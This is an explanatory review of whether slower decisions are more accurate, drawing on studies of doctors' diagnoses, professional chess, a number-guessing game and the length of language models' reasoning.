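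In both groups, wrong diagnoses took 17 seconds longer than correct ones. Given the group averages, this implies that correct diagnoses took roughly 60 seconds and wrong ones 77 in the quick group, compared with 80 and 97 in the thorough group. The thorough group's correct diagnoses therefore took slightly longer than the quick group's wrong ones, so a response time of 80 seconds suggested a wrong diagnosis only if the doctor was trying to be quick.

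Norman and colleagues didn't assign the instructions at random, although the study's title calls it a controlled trial. The quick group took part in 2010 and the thorough group in 2011, so a difference in ability between the groups could have hidden an effect. The 2010 group may also include some of the people in Sherbino and colleagues' study, since both teams recruited at three Canadian sites after that year's exam.

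In *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to fast or slow instructions, which Monteiro describes in a doctoral thesis, *The influence of task demands and experience on diagnostic accuracy* (2013). The fast group had 30 minutes for 20 cases, with an on-screen clock, and had to imagine a busy emergency department with a backlog of patients. The slow group had 45 minutes and instructions to consider all the data before deciding. The fast group averaged 55 seconds per case and the slow group 73. Residents scored 43% under both instructions, while emergency physicians scored 70% when working fast and 71% when working slowly.

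According to Monteiro, the experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 4 percentage points. Hurrying could still have had a smaller effect.

Emergency physicians were faster than residents (54 seconds versus 65) and much more accurate, but making residents work faster didn't make them as accurate as the physicians.

ALQahtani, Rotgans and Mamede (2016), in *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*, found that time pressure made diagnoses less accurate. They randomly divided 42 senior residents at three Saudi hospitals into two groups and gave everyone eight cases. After each case, one group received a message that they were behind schedule. That group took 96 seconds per case and scored 33%, while the other took 152 seconds and scored 51%.

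| Experiment | Participants | Time per case, faster and slower group | Accuracy, faster and slower group |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Norman and colleagues | residents | 69 s, 89 s | 44.5%, 45.0% |
| Monteiro and colleagues | residents | 55 s, 73 s (with physicians) | 43%, 43% |
| Monteiro and colleagues | emergency physicians | 55 s, 73 s (with residents) | 70%, 71% |
| ALQahtani and colleagues | senior residents | 96 s, 152 s | 33%, 51% |

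Hurrying doctors did not raise their accuracy in any of these experiments, as it should have if they got slow cases wrong because they spent too long on them. In Norman and colleagues' study, the doctors' slower answers were worse, but telling them to answer faster would not have improved their accuracy, and the Saudi evidence suggests it could be harmful.

Hurrying may still be worthwhile because it saves time. The fast group in Monteiro and colleagues' experiment saved 18 seconds per case, or six minutes over 20 cases, with no detectable loss of accuracy. Doctors might not save this time in a clinic, because there they have to collect the history and test results that a written case provides.

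### Why time pressure hurt in one experiment

The pressure in the Canadian studies was mild. Researchers in both studies told the fast group to protect their accuracy, so doctors could cut whatever time they didn't need. Monteiro and colleagues' fast group spent only about 18 of their 30 minutes on the cases, and 97% of them finished. The instructions to hurry cut response times by about a quarter in that experiment and by 22% in Norman and colleagues' study, compared with 37% for the repeated messages in the Saudi experiment.

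Those messages may also have caused stress. The hurried Saudi residents still took longer per case than the careful doctors in either Canadian study. The cases differed, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that lack of time wasn't the only problem. Alajaji and colleagues report two proposed explanations for the harm from time pressure: doctors feel more stress, and they think of fewer possible diagnoses.

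Kyllonen and Thomas describe HyGene, a model of the second process, in *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices*, edited by Margolis and Feinberg (2020). In the model, symptoms prompt a doctor to retrieve possible diseases from memory, and the doctor then compares the few that fit in working memory. A doctor with less time considers fewer diseases, and each seems more probable than it should because there are too few alternatives to compare it with. A doctor with only one disease in mind also tends to look for information that would confirm it, instead of a test that would distinguish it from others. The model therefore gives a reason for fast errors, but more time doesn't guarantee a good answer, because a correct diagnosis that doesn't come to mind early is unlikely to come at all.

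In follow-up analyses, ALQahtani and colleagues found that time pressure lowered accuracy only on cases that weren't too difficult, and only among doctors of intermediate experience. But according to a summary on PSNet, an American patient-safety website, the loss was greater on difficult cases. The researchers' version is more plausible, because extra time makes little difference if the doctor recognises the disease at once or has no idea what it is.

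The measured benefit of extra time can depend heavily on which cases are chosen. Suppose an extra minute raises a doctor's chance of being right from 40% to 60% on cases of middling difficulty and makes no difference on the rest. If four of 20 cases are middling, the extra minute raises overall accuracy by 4 percentage points, about the smallest difference that Monteiro and colleagues could reliably detect. If all 20 are middling, it raises accuracy by 20 points, close to the 18-point gap in the Saudi experiment. A case that is middling for a resident may be routine for a specialist.

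Chance may account for some of the disagreement too. The Saudi experiment had only 42 residents, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 32 percentage points. A loss near the bottom of that range would be hard to tell apart from the Canadian results. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), time pressure made emergency physicians faster, without a reliable change in how often they listed the expected diagnosis, a blood clot in the lung. But the analysis included only 39 physicians, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

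### Interruptions

A doctor may also be slow because of an interruption. Monteiro and colleagues interrupted half of their cases with a telephone extension to remember and a multiple-choice question to answer. The interruptions added about 8 seconds to the response time, not counting the time spent on the question, and had no effect on accuracy.

Alajaji and colleagues designed their interruptions to be more disruptive. In their first experiment, residents had to solve word puzzles partway through some cases. In the second, they had to answer realistic requests, such as an intern's question about another patient, and couldn't reread the first part of the case afterwards. The third added time pressure for everyone, so it tested the effect of interruptions under pressure but not the effect of pressure itself. Across the three experiments, which involved 150 residents in all, the researchers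 found no reliable effect of interruptions on accuracy.

An interruption can make an answer slow even when the doctor didn't struggle with the case. But these results don't show that every kind of pause is harmless. Doctors know to return to a case after a telephone call, but they may not notice when their minds wander.

### Second thoughts on the board exam

American data suggest that taking longer can help. In *Blink or Think*, Hess, Lipner and colleagues (2014) analysed 500 residents' answers to 80 multiple-choice diagnosis questions on the internal medicine certification exam. They recorded how long each resident took to give a first answer and whether the resident later changed it. Residents changed 12% of their answers, and changes from wrong to right were almost twice as common as changes from right to wrong.

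The gain was modest. If every change had been either from wrong to right or from right to wrong, a two-to-one ratio would mean about 6.4 improvements and 3.2 new mistakes per resident, a net gain of about three questions out of 80, or 4 percentage points. Some changes were presumably from one wrong answer to another, which would make the gain smaller.

Residents also chose which answers to change, probably those they had come to doubt, so the two-to-one ratio doesn't mean they should have changed more answers. Hess and colleagues conclude that further reflection helps, especially on complex cases, but confirming this would require an experiment that assigns some residents to reflect further.

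An experiment with 47 Canadian medical residents suggests that doctors have some idea of which diagnoses need another look. The residents diagnosed 16 cases and could then go back and revise any of them. They had spent longer on the cases they got wrong and were more likely to return to them. But they changed few diagnoses, and their accuracy barely rose.

Hess, Lipner and Thompson (2013) reported that slower answers on the board exam were generally more often correct, the opposite of what Sherbino and colleagues found. The exam was high-stakes and offered answer options to compare, while Sherbino's graduates were volunteers diagnosing cases after their exam. The 2014 analysis also accounted for each resident's ability and each question's difficulty. Any of these differences could have reversed the relation, so the negative correlation among the Canadian graduates isn't a general fact about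 medical diagnosis.

A randomized experiment gives clearer evidence that time limits can lower scores. In the foreword to Margolis and Feinberg's book, Mark Raymond describes the experiment, which the National Board of Medical Examiners ran on an American licensing exam. Candidates scored higher when they had more time, and low scorers gained the most. Extra time may help candidates reach the last questions as well as think longer about each one.

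### What doctors do with extra time

Extra time should help most when it lets a doctor obtain something that was missing. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* tested people on 16 clinical questions with three possible answers each. They first answered without help or a time limit and did about as well as chance. They then answered again with a medical search tool, under one of three levels of time pressure:

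| Time pressure | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 31% | 41% |
| Medium | 35% | 55% |
| Low | 36% | 65% |

The tool raised accuracy by 10 percentage points under high pressure and 29 under low pressure. Its users didn't know the answers but could look for them, so more time gave them more information. A doctor reading a written case can only reread it and search memory, which may be why an extra 20 seconds didn't help the residents in Norman and colleagues' study.

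Doctors can still make better use of what they already know through structured reflection, in which they return to the case, write down the findings that conflict with their first diagnosis, and consider alternatives. This has helped fairly consistently in experiments, although the benefit depends on knowledge. In one comparison, careful analysis helped residents only on complex cases, because they could already solve the simple ones. It helped medical students only on simple cases, because they didn't know enough to solve the complex ones.

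### Looking for an inverted U

Most of these studies couldn't have detected an inverted U, because they looked for a straight-line relation or compared only two groups. In *Blink or Think*, Hess and colleagues call the relation between time and accuracy "complex", which could mean that it is curved or that its slope differs between residents and between questions.

The 2021 experiment may have produced both fast and slow errors. Although the attempt to induce bias failed overall, some residents gave the diagnosis from the earlier case. They gave these wrong answers about as quickly as correct ones and apparently faster than other wrong answers, though that difference could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, familiar but wrong diagnoses would be fast errors, like the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem, while other errors would come from long, unsuccessful searches. There were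 too few biased answers to test this properly.

In *The influence of viewing time on visual diagnostic accuracy*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) showed doctors chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). They used seven viewing times, from 175 milliseconds to 20 seconds, which was enough to look for a curve in accuracy. In the first study, doctors saw each image for a second or less and judged whether it was normal. They correctly flagged 78% of the abnormal X-rays and 67% of the abnormal electrocardiograms. In the second, they had 1 to 20 seconds and also had to give a diagnosis. Overall accuracy was 74% for both kinds of image.

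These averages combine several viewing times, so they can't show whether accuracy peaked at one of them, even though the paper's subtitle is "Less is more". Monteiro and colleagues report that the effect of viewing time depended slightly on doctors' experience, but only for how often they caught abnormal heart tracings and how often they raised false alarms on X-rays. The study controlled how long each image stayed on the screen, not how long doctors thought about it.

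## Professional chess and a number-guessing game

Professional chess players make dozens of timed decisions in every game, and in one economics experiment students played a guessing game ten times in a row for money. In both settings, researchers can compare the same person's slower and quicker decisions against the same opponents, so differences in general ability don't affect the comparison.

### Slower moves in tournament chess

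Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves from professional tournaments. All the players were rated at least 2,500, the level required to become a grandmaster. The researchers left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often play from memory. They checked the other moves with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, and counted a move as correct if it was the program's first choice.

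Stockfish also provided two measures of difficulty. Complexity was the number of positions the program had to examine to search 22 moves ahead. The evaluation gap was the difference in value, measured in pawns, between the best move and the second best, so a large gap means that one move stands out. Sunde and colleagues controlled for both measures and for the time left on the player's clock. They compared each move with the same player's other moves in the same game, and also controlled for the move number and whether the player was ahead or behind.

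The table shows how the chance of finding the best move changed, in percentage points, with all these controls in place:

| Format | Moves | Each extra minute spent on the move | Each extra minute left on the clock |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classical (at least 2 hours per player) | 80,633 | −1.8 | +0.08 |
| Rapid (typically 15 minutes) | 62,825 | −10.8 | +0.6 |
| Blitz (typically 3 minutes) | 73,945 | −55.0 | +2.2 |

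Slower moves were worse in all three formats. The blitz figure looks large because it is per minute, and a minute is a third of the usual starting time. It equals 0.9 points per second. In classical chess, the decline was 2.3 points per minute before the researchers controlled for complexity, the evaluation gap and the time left, so these three factors explain only about a fifth of it.

An earlier version, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022), covered 80,359 moves from 1,592 classical games. Players took 2.7 minutes per move on average and found the best move 56.5% of the time. A decline of 1.8 percentage points per minute is substantial, since a move that took five minutes longer than another would be about 9 points less likely to be the best one.

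The 2026 study also tested whether accuracy rose and then fell as moves took longer. Sunde and colleagues sorted the moves in each format into ten equal groups by speed and estimated accuracy in each group with the same controls. Accuracy fell steadily from the fastest group to the slowest, by similar amounts in all three formats, so these data show no sign that very fast moves were less accurate.

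The decline is roughly a straight line when moves are ranked by speed, but it wouldn't be straight in minutes. Most moves are quick and a few are extremely slow. The longest in the 2022 data took over an hour. The slowest group therefore covers a much wider range of times than the others, so each extra minute makes less difference there.

Fast errors may be missing because professionals who move at once usually have a good reason, such as an obvious recapture. That can't be the whole explanation, since slower moves were still worse when the researchers left out positions that followed a capture or a check. Players can also think while the opponent's clock is running, so an accurate move recorded as taking five seconds may have followed ten minutes of thought.

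By contrast, accuracy rose and then fell with response time on half of the chess endgames that Much and Mutak analysed. In their study, many people of varying strength faced the same positions under a deadline, whereas in the tournament data each player faces a new position on every move and chooses which to answer quickly.

### Time left on the clock

Among moves that took the same amount of time, players found the best move more often when they had more time left on the clock. In the 2022 version, ten extra minutes went with a 0.6-percentage-point higher chance of finding the best move after the researchers accounted for decision time and two measures of difficulty. Without those adjustments, ten extra minutes went with a 1.9-point lower chance. Players with ten more minutes left spent about one minute longer on the move, and moves that took longer tended to be worse.

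Sunde and colleagues suggest that having more time in reserve reduces stress or mental load. But comparing moves that took the same amount of time raises the same problem as in Gonthier's matrix experiment. A player who spends five minutes on a move with ten minutes left probably finds it harder than a player who spends five minutes with an hour left, so the moves made with more time in reserve may have been easier.

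### Difficulty for the program and for the player

The controls for complexity and the evaluation gap measure how hard a position is for Stockfish, which can differ from how hard it is for the player. A grandmaster may struggle with a position that is simple for the program because it is unfamiliar, or find a complex one easy after playing a similar game last month. If players take longer on positions they find hard, and still get more of them wrong, slower moves will be worse on average even if every extra minute helps.

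An invented example shows how this could produce the estimate for classical chess. Suppose two positions look equally difficult to Stockfish, but the player finds the second harder and spends five more minutes on it. With equal time on both, the player's chance of finding the best move would be 15 percentage points lower in the second. Each extra minute raises the chance by one point, so the five minutes recover 5 of the 15 points. The player is then 10 points less likely to find the best move after thinking five minutes longer, a decline of 2 points per minute. If the player took this decline as a reason to move sooner in the second position, the chance of finding the best move there would fall by up to 5 points.

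Sunde and colleagues favour this kind of explanation and tried to measure difficulty for humans more directly. They used Maia, a chess program trained to predict the moves of human players rated around 1,900. Maia doesn't search ahead, so its predictions are closer to what a person might see at a glance. Professionals found better moves when Maia's predicted move was close to the best one, which suggests that this closeness reflects something about difficulty for humans. But adding these measures barely changed the decline in performance with time.

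This could mean that difficulty isn't the cause, or that Maia measures difficulty too crudely. The second explanation is plausible because the study used a version of Maia that imitates players far weaker than those in the study, and because Maia can't account for what a particular grandmaster has overlooked. The decline was also steeper when Maia predicted the best move. Most strong players should find the best move easily in those positions, so a long delay may be a sign that the player has missed it.

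The decline was also smaller when the evaluation gap was larger. In classical games, it was about 2 points per minute in an average position, but less than 1 when the best move was two or three pawns better than the next. Sunde and colleagues infer that thinking for longer helps little when the best moves are hard to tell apart. This pattern is fragile, because it reversed in the 2022 version when the researchers measured how many pawns a move lost instead of whether it was the best one. The overall decline held under both measures.

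Sunde and colleagues also note that the decline fits Fudenberg and colleagues' model of optimal stopping with unknown difficulty, in which later decisions are less accurate on average.

### Fast by choice and fast by necessity

If thinking longer made grandmasters' moves worse, they should play better with less time. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) compared the play of 20 grandmasters in standard and blitz tournaments held together in Wijk aan Zee, the Netherlands, in 1998 and 1999. The standard games allowed about three minutes per move and the blitz games 7.5 seconds. Each of the 104 standard games had a matching blitz game between the same two players. Vidulich and Tsang counted any move worse than a chess program's choice as a blunder, however small the difference.

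| Games | Moves that were blunders | Average size of a blunder | Average loss over all moves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 20% | 0.98 pawns | 0.20 pawns |
| Blitz | 27% | 1.45 pawns | 0.38 pawns |

The grandmasters blundered more often and made larger blunders when they had less time. Eighteen of the 20 lost more per move in blitz. The same people played both formats, so differences in ability can't explain the result, but the games weren't randomly assigned to the two formats, and players may care less about a blitz game.

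A second set of data covers 11 world championship matches between seven players, who had to complete their first 40 moves within 150 minutes. From move 21 to move 35, moves that took less than a minute lost fewer pawns on average than slower ones. Over the next five moves, when many players were short of time, fast moves were worse than slow ones. After move 40, the players received more time and slowed down, and fast moves were again better.

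World champions therefore played good quick moves when they could have taken longer, and much worse ones when they had five minutes or less to reach move 40. A comparison that ignores how much time was left would mix these two kinds of fast move.

Fast moves had the fewest blunders of any group, but also the largest, averaging more than a pawn. Vidulich and Tsang suggest that players slowed down in difficult positions and used the time to avoid serious mistakes. If so, counting best moves understates the value of thinking, because it gives a slight inaccuracy the same weight as the loss of a queen.

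### A game about other people's guesses

Chess positions vary so much that nobody can fully match a player's slow moves with quick ones. The number-guessing game is much simpler. In *Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking*, Gill and Prowse (2023) studied how long people thought in repeated rounds of this game. The details are in their last working version, which has the same title (Gill and Prowse, 2022). The players were 780 students at the University of Arizona, in fixed groups of three.

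In each round, every player secretly chooses a whole number from 0 to 100. The player closest to 70% of the group's average wins six dollars, and players who tie share the prize. For example, if the three players choose 50, 30 and 20, the average is 33.3 and 70% of that is 23.3, so the player who chose 20 wins.

The game has one Nash equilibrium (a set of choices where no player could gain by changing only their own), in which everyone chooses zero. If all three players chose 20, they would share the prize, but any of them could have won all of it by choosing 19. The same reasoning applies to every number above zero. In experiments, people usually start well above zero and move towards it over the rounds.

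Zero isn't always the best choice, however. If the other two players choose 50 and 30, a player who chooses zero brings the target down to 18.7, and the player who chose 30 wins. Any number from 14 to 29 would have beaten them both. A good player therefore has to predict how far the others have moved towards zero.

The students had 90 seconds to choose a number in each of ten rounds, and then saw everyone's numbers. They took 27 seconds on average. Answering early gained them nothing, because all the groups moved on together when the 90 seconds were up.

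### Longer than usual for the same person

How long people normally think depends on what has just happened in the game. Gill and Prowse sorted the rounds into eleven situations by the order of the three numbers in the previous round, how much the player had earned, and whether everyone had chosen zero. Students thought for 15 seconds on average after everyone had chosen zero, and for 30 seconds after they had won with the middle number.

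The researchers then compared the time each student took in a round with that student's average time in the same situation. For example, if a student wins with the middle number three times and thinks for 20, 25 and 45 seconds in the rounds that follow, the average is 30 seconds, so the third decision took 15 seconds longer than usual. This is a kind of residual response time, but it rests on very few rounds. The analysis used 4,774 decisions from 1,763 combinations of student and situation, an average of fewer than three per combination.

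When students thought for a minute longer than usual, they were 5.9 percentage points less likely to win and earned 27 cents less, about 13% of average earnings. A minute is a very large difference in a game with a 90-second limit. For a 15-second delay, the same estimates imply a loss of about 1.5 percentage points and 7 cents. The estimates are also imprecise. For a one-minute delay, the 95% interval for the drop in the chance of winning runs from 0.4 to 11.4 points, and the interval for earnings just includes zero.

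The result held when the researchers controlled for how often the student had already met the situation, and when they allowed each student a separate trend over the rounds. It probably applies to some students much more than others. For about 63% of students, thinking times varied by about 23 seconds for reasons unrelated to the situation. The other students' times varied by only about 6 seconds, so they had few unusually slow decisions to compare.

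Comparing different students gives the opposite result:

| Comparison | Chance of winning | Earnings per round |
|---|---:|---:|
| Students whose average thinking time was one minute longer | +6.0 points | +38 cents |
| The same student in the same situation, thinking one minute longer than usual | −5.9 points | −27 cents |

The abstract of Gill and Prowse's 2017 version, *Strategic complexity and the value of thinking*, reports both results, but the abstract of the 2023 article mentions only the second. The full text of the 2022 version still includes the first, which Gill and Prowse present as a replication of earlier findings from other games, so they hadn't withdrawn it.

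The two results are compatible. Students who reasoned further about what the others would do took about three seconds longer on average and chose lower numbers, so slow students were more often careful ones. But a student who takes longer than usual in one round may be having trouble with that particular decision, and hasn't become a more careful person.

Gill and Prowse tested only for a straight-line relation, so they could have missed an inverted U. They cite one forecasting study, by Moritz and colleagues, that found an inverted U. Moritz and colleagues predicted how long each person would take, allowing for learning, and people made worse forecasts when they were much faster or much slower than predicted.

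### Moving away from zero

Gill and Prowse attribute the losses to a tendency to move away from equilibrium play. When students thought for a minute longer than usual, they were 2.7 percentage points less likely to choose zero and 5.7 percentage points more likely to choose a higher number than in the previous round. Groups usually choose lower numbers over time, so a player who chooses a higher one tends to end up too high.

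This probably explains only part of the loss. Students won or shared the prize in about 43% of rounds. If every extra increase turned a 43% chance of winning into zero, the overall chance of winning would fall by 5.7% × 43%, or about 2.5 points, which is less than half of the 5.9-point loss. The increases could explain more of the loss if they happened mainly when the student would otherwise have had a good chance of winning. Both estimates are also imprecise. Students may also have lost by lowering their numbers too little or too much, which neither measure would detect.

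### Overthinking or confusion

In the 2017 abstract, Gill and Prowse concluded that "overthinking is detrimental to performance". "Overthinking" implies that the students would have chosen better if they had stopped sooner. A player might start with a sensible low number, then raise it because they imagine the others are about to go up. But a student who has lost track of the game would also take longer, choose a higher number and lose. In that case confusion causes both the delay and the loss, and stopping sooner wouldn't help.

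In the 2022 version, Gill and Prowse favour the second explanation. They dropped the word "overthinking" from the abstract, and they warn that the result doesn't mean people would do better if forced to think for less time. They use a model by Alaoui and Penta, in which people reason in steps and stop when the next step is no longer worth the effort. When a decision is hard, each step takes longer, and people may complete fewer of them.

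In an invented example, a player starts from the guess that the others will choose 50. One step of reasoning gives 70% of 50, which is 35. A second step assumes that the others have worked this out too, and gives 24.5, and a third gives about 17. (This ignores the player's own small effect on the average.)

| Invented round | Time per step | Steps completed | Total time | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
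| Normal | 8 s | 3 | 24 s | 17 |
| Confusing | 18 s | 2 | 36 s | 24.5 |
| Confusing, stopped at 24 s | 18 s | 1 | 24 s | 35 |

The player thinks for 12 seconds longer in the confusing round and ends up further from equilibrium, as in the data. But if the player had stopped at the normal time, the choice would have been even further from equilibrium.

Other experiments also give little support to the idea that people overthink in this game. Gill and Prowse cite one by Agranov and colleagues, who recorded people's choices at several moments while they were thinking. The more sophisticated players chose lower numbers as time went on, so further thought moved them towards equilibrium. In another, by Kocher and Sutter, groups with only 15 seconds per decision moved towards equilibrium more slowly. Gill and Prowse caution that a time limit affects all the players in a group, so people may choose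 differently because they expect the others to be hurried.

A direct test would record a provisional choice at each student's usual response time, let the student keep thinking, and then compare the provisional and final choices against the numbers the other two players chose. If the provisional choices won more often, the extra thinking made the choices worse. The 2022 analysis has only the final choices, so it can't show whether a student abandoned a good idea or never had one.

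### Spending too long on one move

People can also overthink in another sense, when further thought improves a decision but uses up time that would help more with later ones. This can happen in chess but not in the guessing game, where unused seconds are lost.

Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, studied millions of online chess games with limits from 15 seconds to 15 minutes per player. Because players take longer on harder moves, Howard compared similar moves in games with different time limits. Players with longer limits spent more time on moves of similar difficulty, and their moves were better. Howard then estimated how much each extra second reduced a player's chance of winning by leaving less time for later moves.

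Strong players balanced the two well. Weaker players spent too long on their moves, as did players who were already short of time.

After the website warned players that they were low on time, with a beep and a change in the colour of the clock, they moved faster and made larger mistakes on average. Weaker players reacted more strongly. Howard interprets this as a better use of time, since the players had been spending too long on each move. The larger mistakes also suggest that the extra time had been improving their moves.

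In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 12 million online games and found that players thought longer in positions where further calculation was more useful. This tendency was greater in stronger players. A long think therefore often means that the player has recognized a position where thinking is worthwhile, even if the move that follows is more likely than usual to be wrong.

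## The length of reasoning in language models

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. The number of tokens in that working, called reasoning tokens, is the model's counterpart to thinking time. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) notes that response time is almost proportional to the number of tokens. Unlike a person's response time, the token count doesn't include reading the question or pressing a key.

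A model can attempt the same problem twenty times with no memory of earlier attempts. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Researchers can also stop an attempt at any point and ask for an answer. They can therefore test separately whether models reason longer on harder problems, whether longer attempts at the same problem are more often wrong, and whether changing the length of an attempt changes its accuracy.

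### Harder problems take people and models longer

In 2025, de Varda and colleagues compared human response times with the length of models' reasoning on seven kinds of problem. According to MIT News, the problems that took people longest also needed the most processing from the models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the correlations for the model DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem. The correlation between the averages for each kind was 0.97, though this is based on only seven data points.

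Wordy problems could produce such a correlation, since they take people longer to read and may also lead models to reason for longer. Arthur (2026) controlled for this in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. 120 people chose the better of two explanations for events in short stories, with 160 items in all. Item length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time. After Arthur removed its influence, the correlations between people's times and reasoning tokens ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, still reached 0.20 when told to think step by step, and the gap between it and DeepSeek-R1 could be due to chance.

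Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, set the difficulty in advance. In the study, 1,854 people and six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided which of two social media posts was more likely to break a rule against hate speech. The choice is harder when both posts contain the same slur. People took 31% longer over those pairs, and the models used between 51% and 306% more tokens. For single decisions, the correlation between time and tokens was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged over pairs with the same combination of slurs. Token counts therefore show which kinds of decision people find hard, but only weakly predict how long one person will take over a single decision.

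These correlations don't show that people and models solve problems in the same way. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the length of reasoning often reflects how closely a problem resembles the model's training data. It also describes a study in which reasoning grew longer as problems became more complex, then shorter on the most complex ones, even though the model had tokens left. Students' times on Raven's matrices followed a similar pattern.

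In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds on the surgery exam questions it answered correctly and 2.5 seconds on those it got wrong. Question difficulty may also explain this difference.

### Repeated attempts at the same problem

Comparing attempts at the same problem rules out this explanation. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four models attempt each question 20 times. They calculated accuracy separately for the shortest attempt at each question, the longest, and one picked at random. The table gives average accuracy on 90 questions from three mathematics competitions, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

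| Model | Shortest attempt | Random attempt | Longest attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LN-Super-49B | 63% (7,083) | 48% (12,270) | 29% (19,098) |
| R1-32B | 60% (5,791) | 56% (11,218) | 38% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71% (10,109) | 69% (14,685) | 57% (21,867) |
| R1-670B | 83% (12,750) | 78% (18,954) | 59% (24,615) |

The longest attempts were much less accurate with every model. The shortest attempts' advantage over a random attempt is less certain, since it was only 2 to 5 percentage points for three of the models. These averages show no sign that very short attempts do worse, so they don't form an inverted U. But *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), which also sorted attempts by length, found that accuracy didn't consistently rise or fall as length increased.

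Even here, length only predicts accuracy. A model that starts with a bad idea may take longer because it has to go back and try something else, and Hassid and colleagues found more backtracking in long attempts. Stopping such an attempt early wouldn't give the model the right idea.

For some purposes, though, it is enough that length predicts accuracy. Hassid and colleagues propose running several attempts at once, stopping them all when the first three finish, and taking the majority answer of those three. With the same amount of computation, this was more accurate than a majority vote over all the attempts, and it was up to 33% faster.

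### People who stop and models that go on

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same item in both people and models. The main test used 400 visual puzzles in which the solver must work out how one coloured grid turns into another. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer reasoning from the models, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30.

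On the same puzzle, however, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were roughly 50% longer than their successful ones. Each model answered each puzzle only once, so Wang was comparing different models, and differences in their ability may have contributed to the result. Hassid and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing repeated attempts by the same model, and they also found that failed attempts were longer.

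Many of the people who failed seem to have given up early. The fastest quarter of their failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", than their successful ones, even after Wang controlled for length.

Problems that required intuitive judgment showed a similar contrast, although the evidence for people was weaker. But on a test of relations between things, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed each group separately. Each model made only five to eight errors on that test, so the result for models is uncertain.

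On the grid puzzles, the only similarity between people and models is that both take longer on harder items. In other tasks, such as diagnosing written cases, people's slow answers were more often wrong, and a plot of their accuracy against time could look much like a model's, though the similarity is only in the shape. People's slow errors may come from gaps in knowledge, daydreaming or tiredness. Models can have gaps in knowledge too, but nothing in these studies suggests that they have a counterpart to daydreaming or tiredness.

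### Stopping a model partway through

Researchers have to vary the length of reasoning to find out whether length itself affects accuracy. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 16 attempts at each of 963 questions from six models. They cut off each attempt about every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cutoff. For each attempt, they found the earliest cutoff with the highest accuracy and measured how far accuracy had fallen by the end.

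The models were GPT-OSS-20B, two versions of Qwen3 and three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The questions came from AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

| Questions | Correct with no reasoning | Correct with full reasoning | Fall from the best point | Tokens after the best point |
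|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME | 13% | 67% | 4.9 points | 57% |
| MATH500 | 69% | 95% | 1.8 points | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37% | 63% | 17.0 points | 61% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26% | 62% | 12.4 points | 60% |
| Average | 36% | 72% | 9.0 points | 64% |

Reasoning doubled average accuracy, but almost two thirds of the tokens came after the best point. Most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged.

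The 9-point fall overstates the harm, because Guan and colleagues picked each best cut-off after seeing the results. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at all 20 cut-offs. With 16 answers at each, the best cut-off would score about 73% on average by chance, so the method would report a 23-point fall where there is none. Guan and colleagues measured a fall of 11.1 points with four answers per cut-off and 9.0 with 16, so more answers would probably shrink it further.

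The estimate is steadier when all 16 attempts at a question have the same token limit, because each possible limit is then judged on 256 answers. With the best limit for each question, again chosen in hindsight, average accuracy was about 76%, compared with 72% for full reasoning. Apart from variation between attempts, reasoning for too long therefore seems to lower these models' accuracy on a typical question by a few percentage points at most. The possible reduction in tokens is larger, since well-chosen limits could match the accuracy of full reasoning with 35% of the tokens. The practical stopping methods that Guan and colleagues tested fell short of these ideal results.

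*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with models that reason about images. It distinguishes verbose overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer and keeps it while writing more, from harmful overthinking, in which the model reaches the right answer and then changes to a wrong one. On a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, the model R1-VL got 26% right without reasoning and 53% with full reasoning. Stopping each attempt at the first correct answer would have raised its score to 69%.

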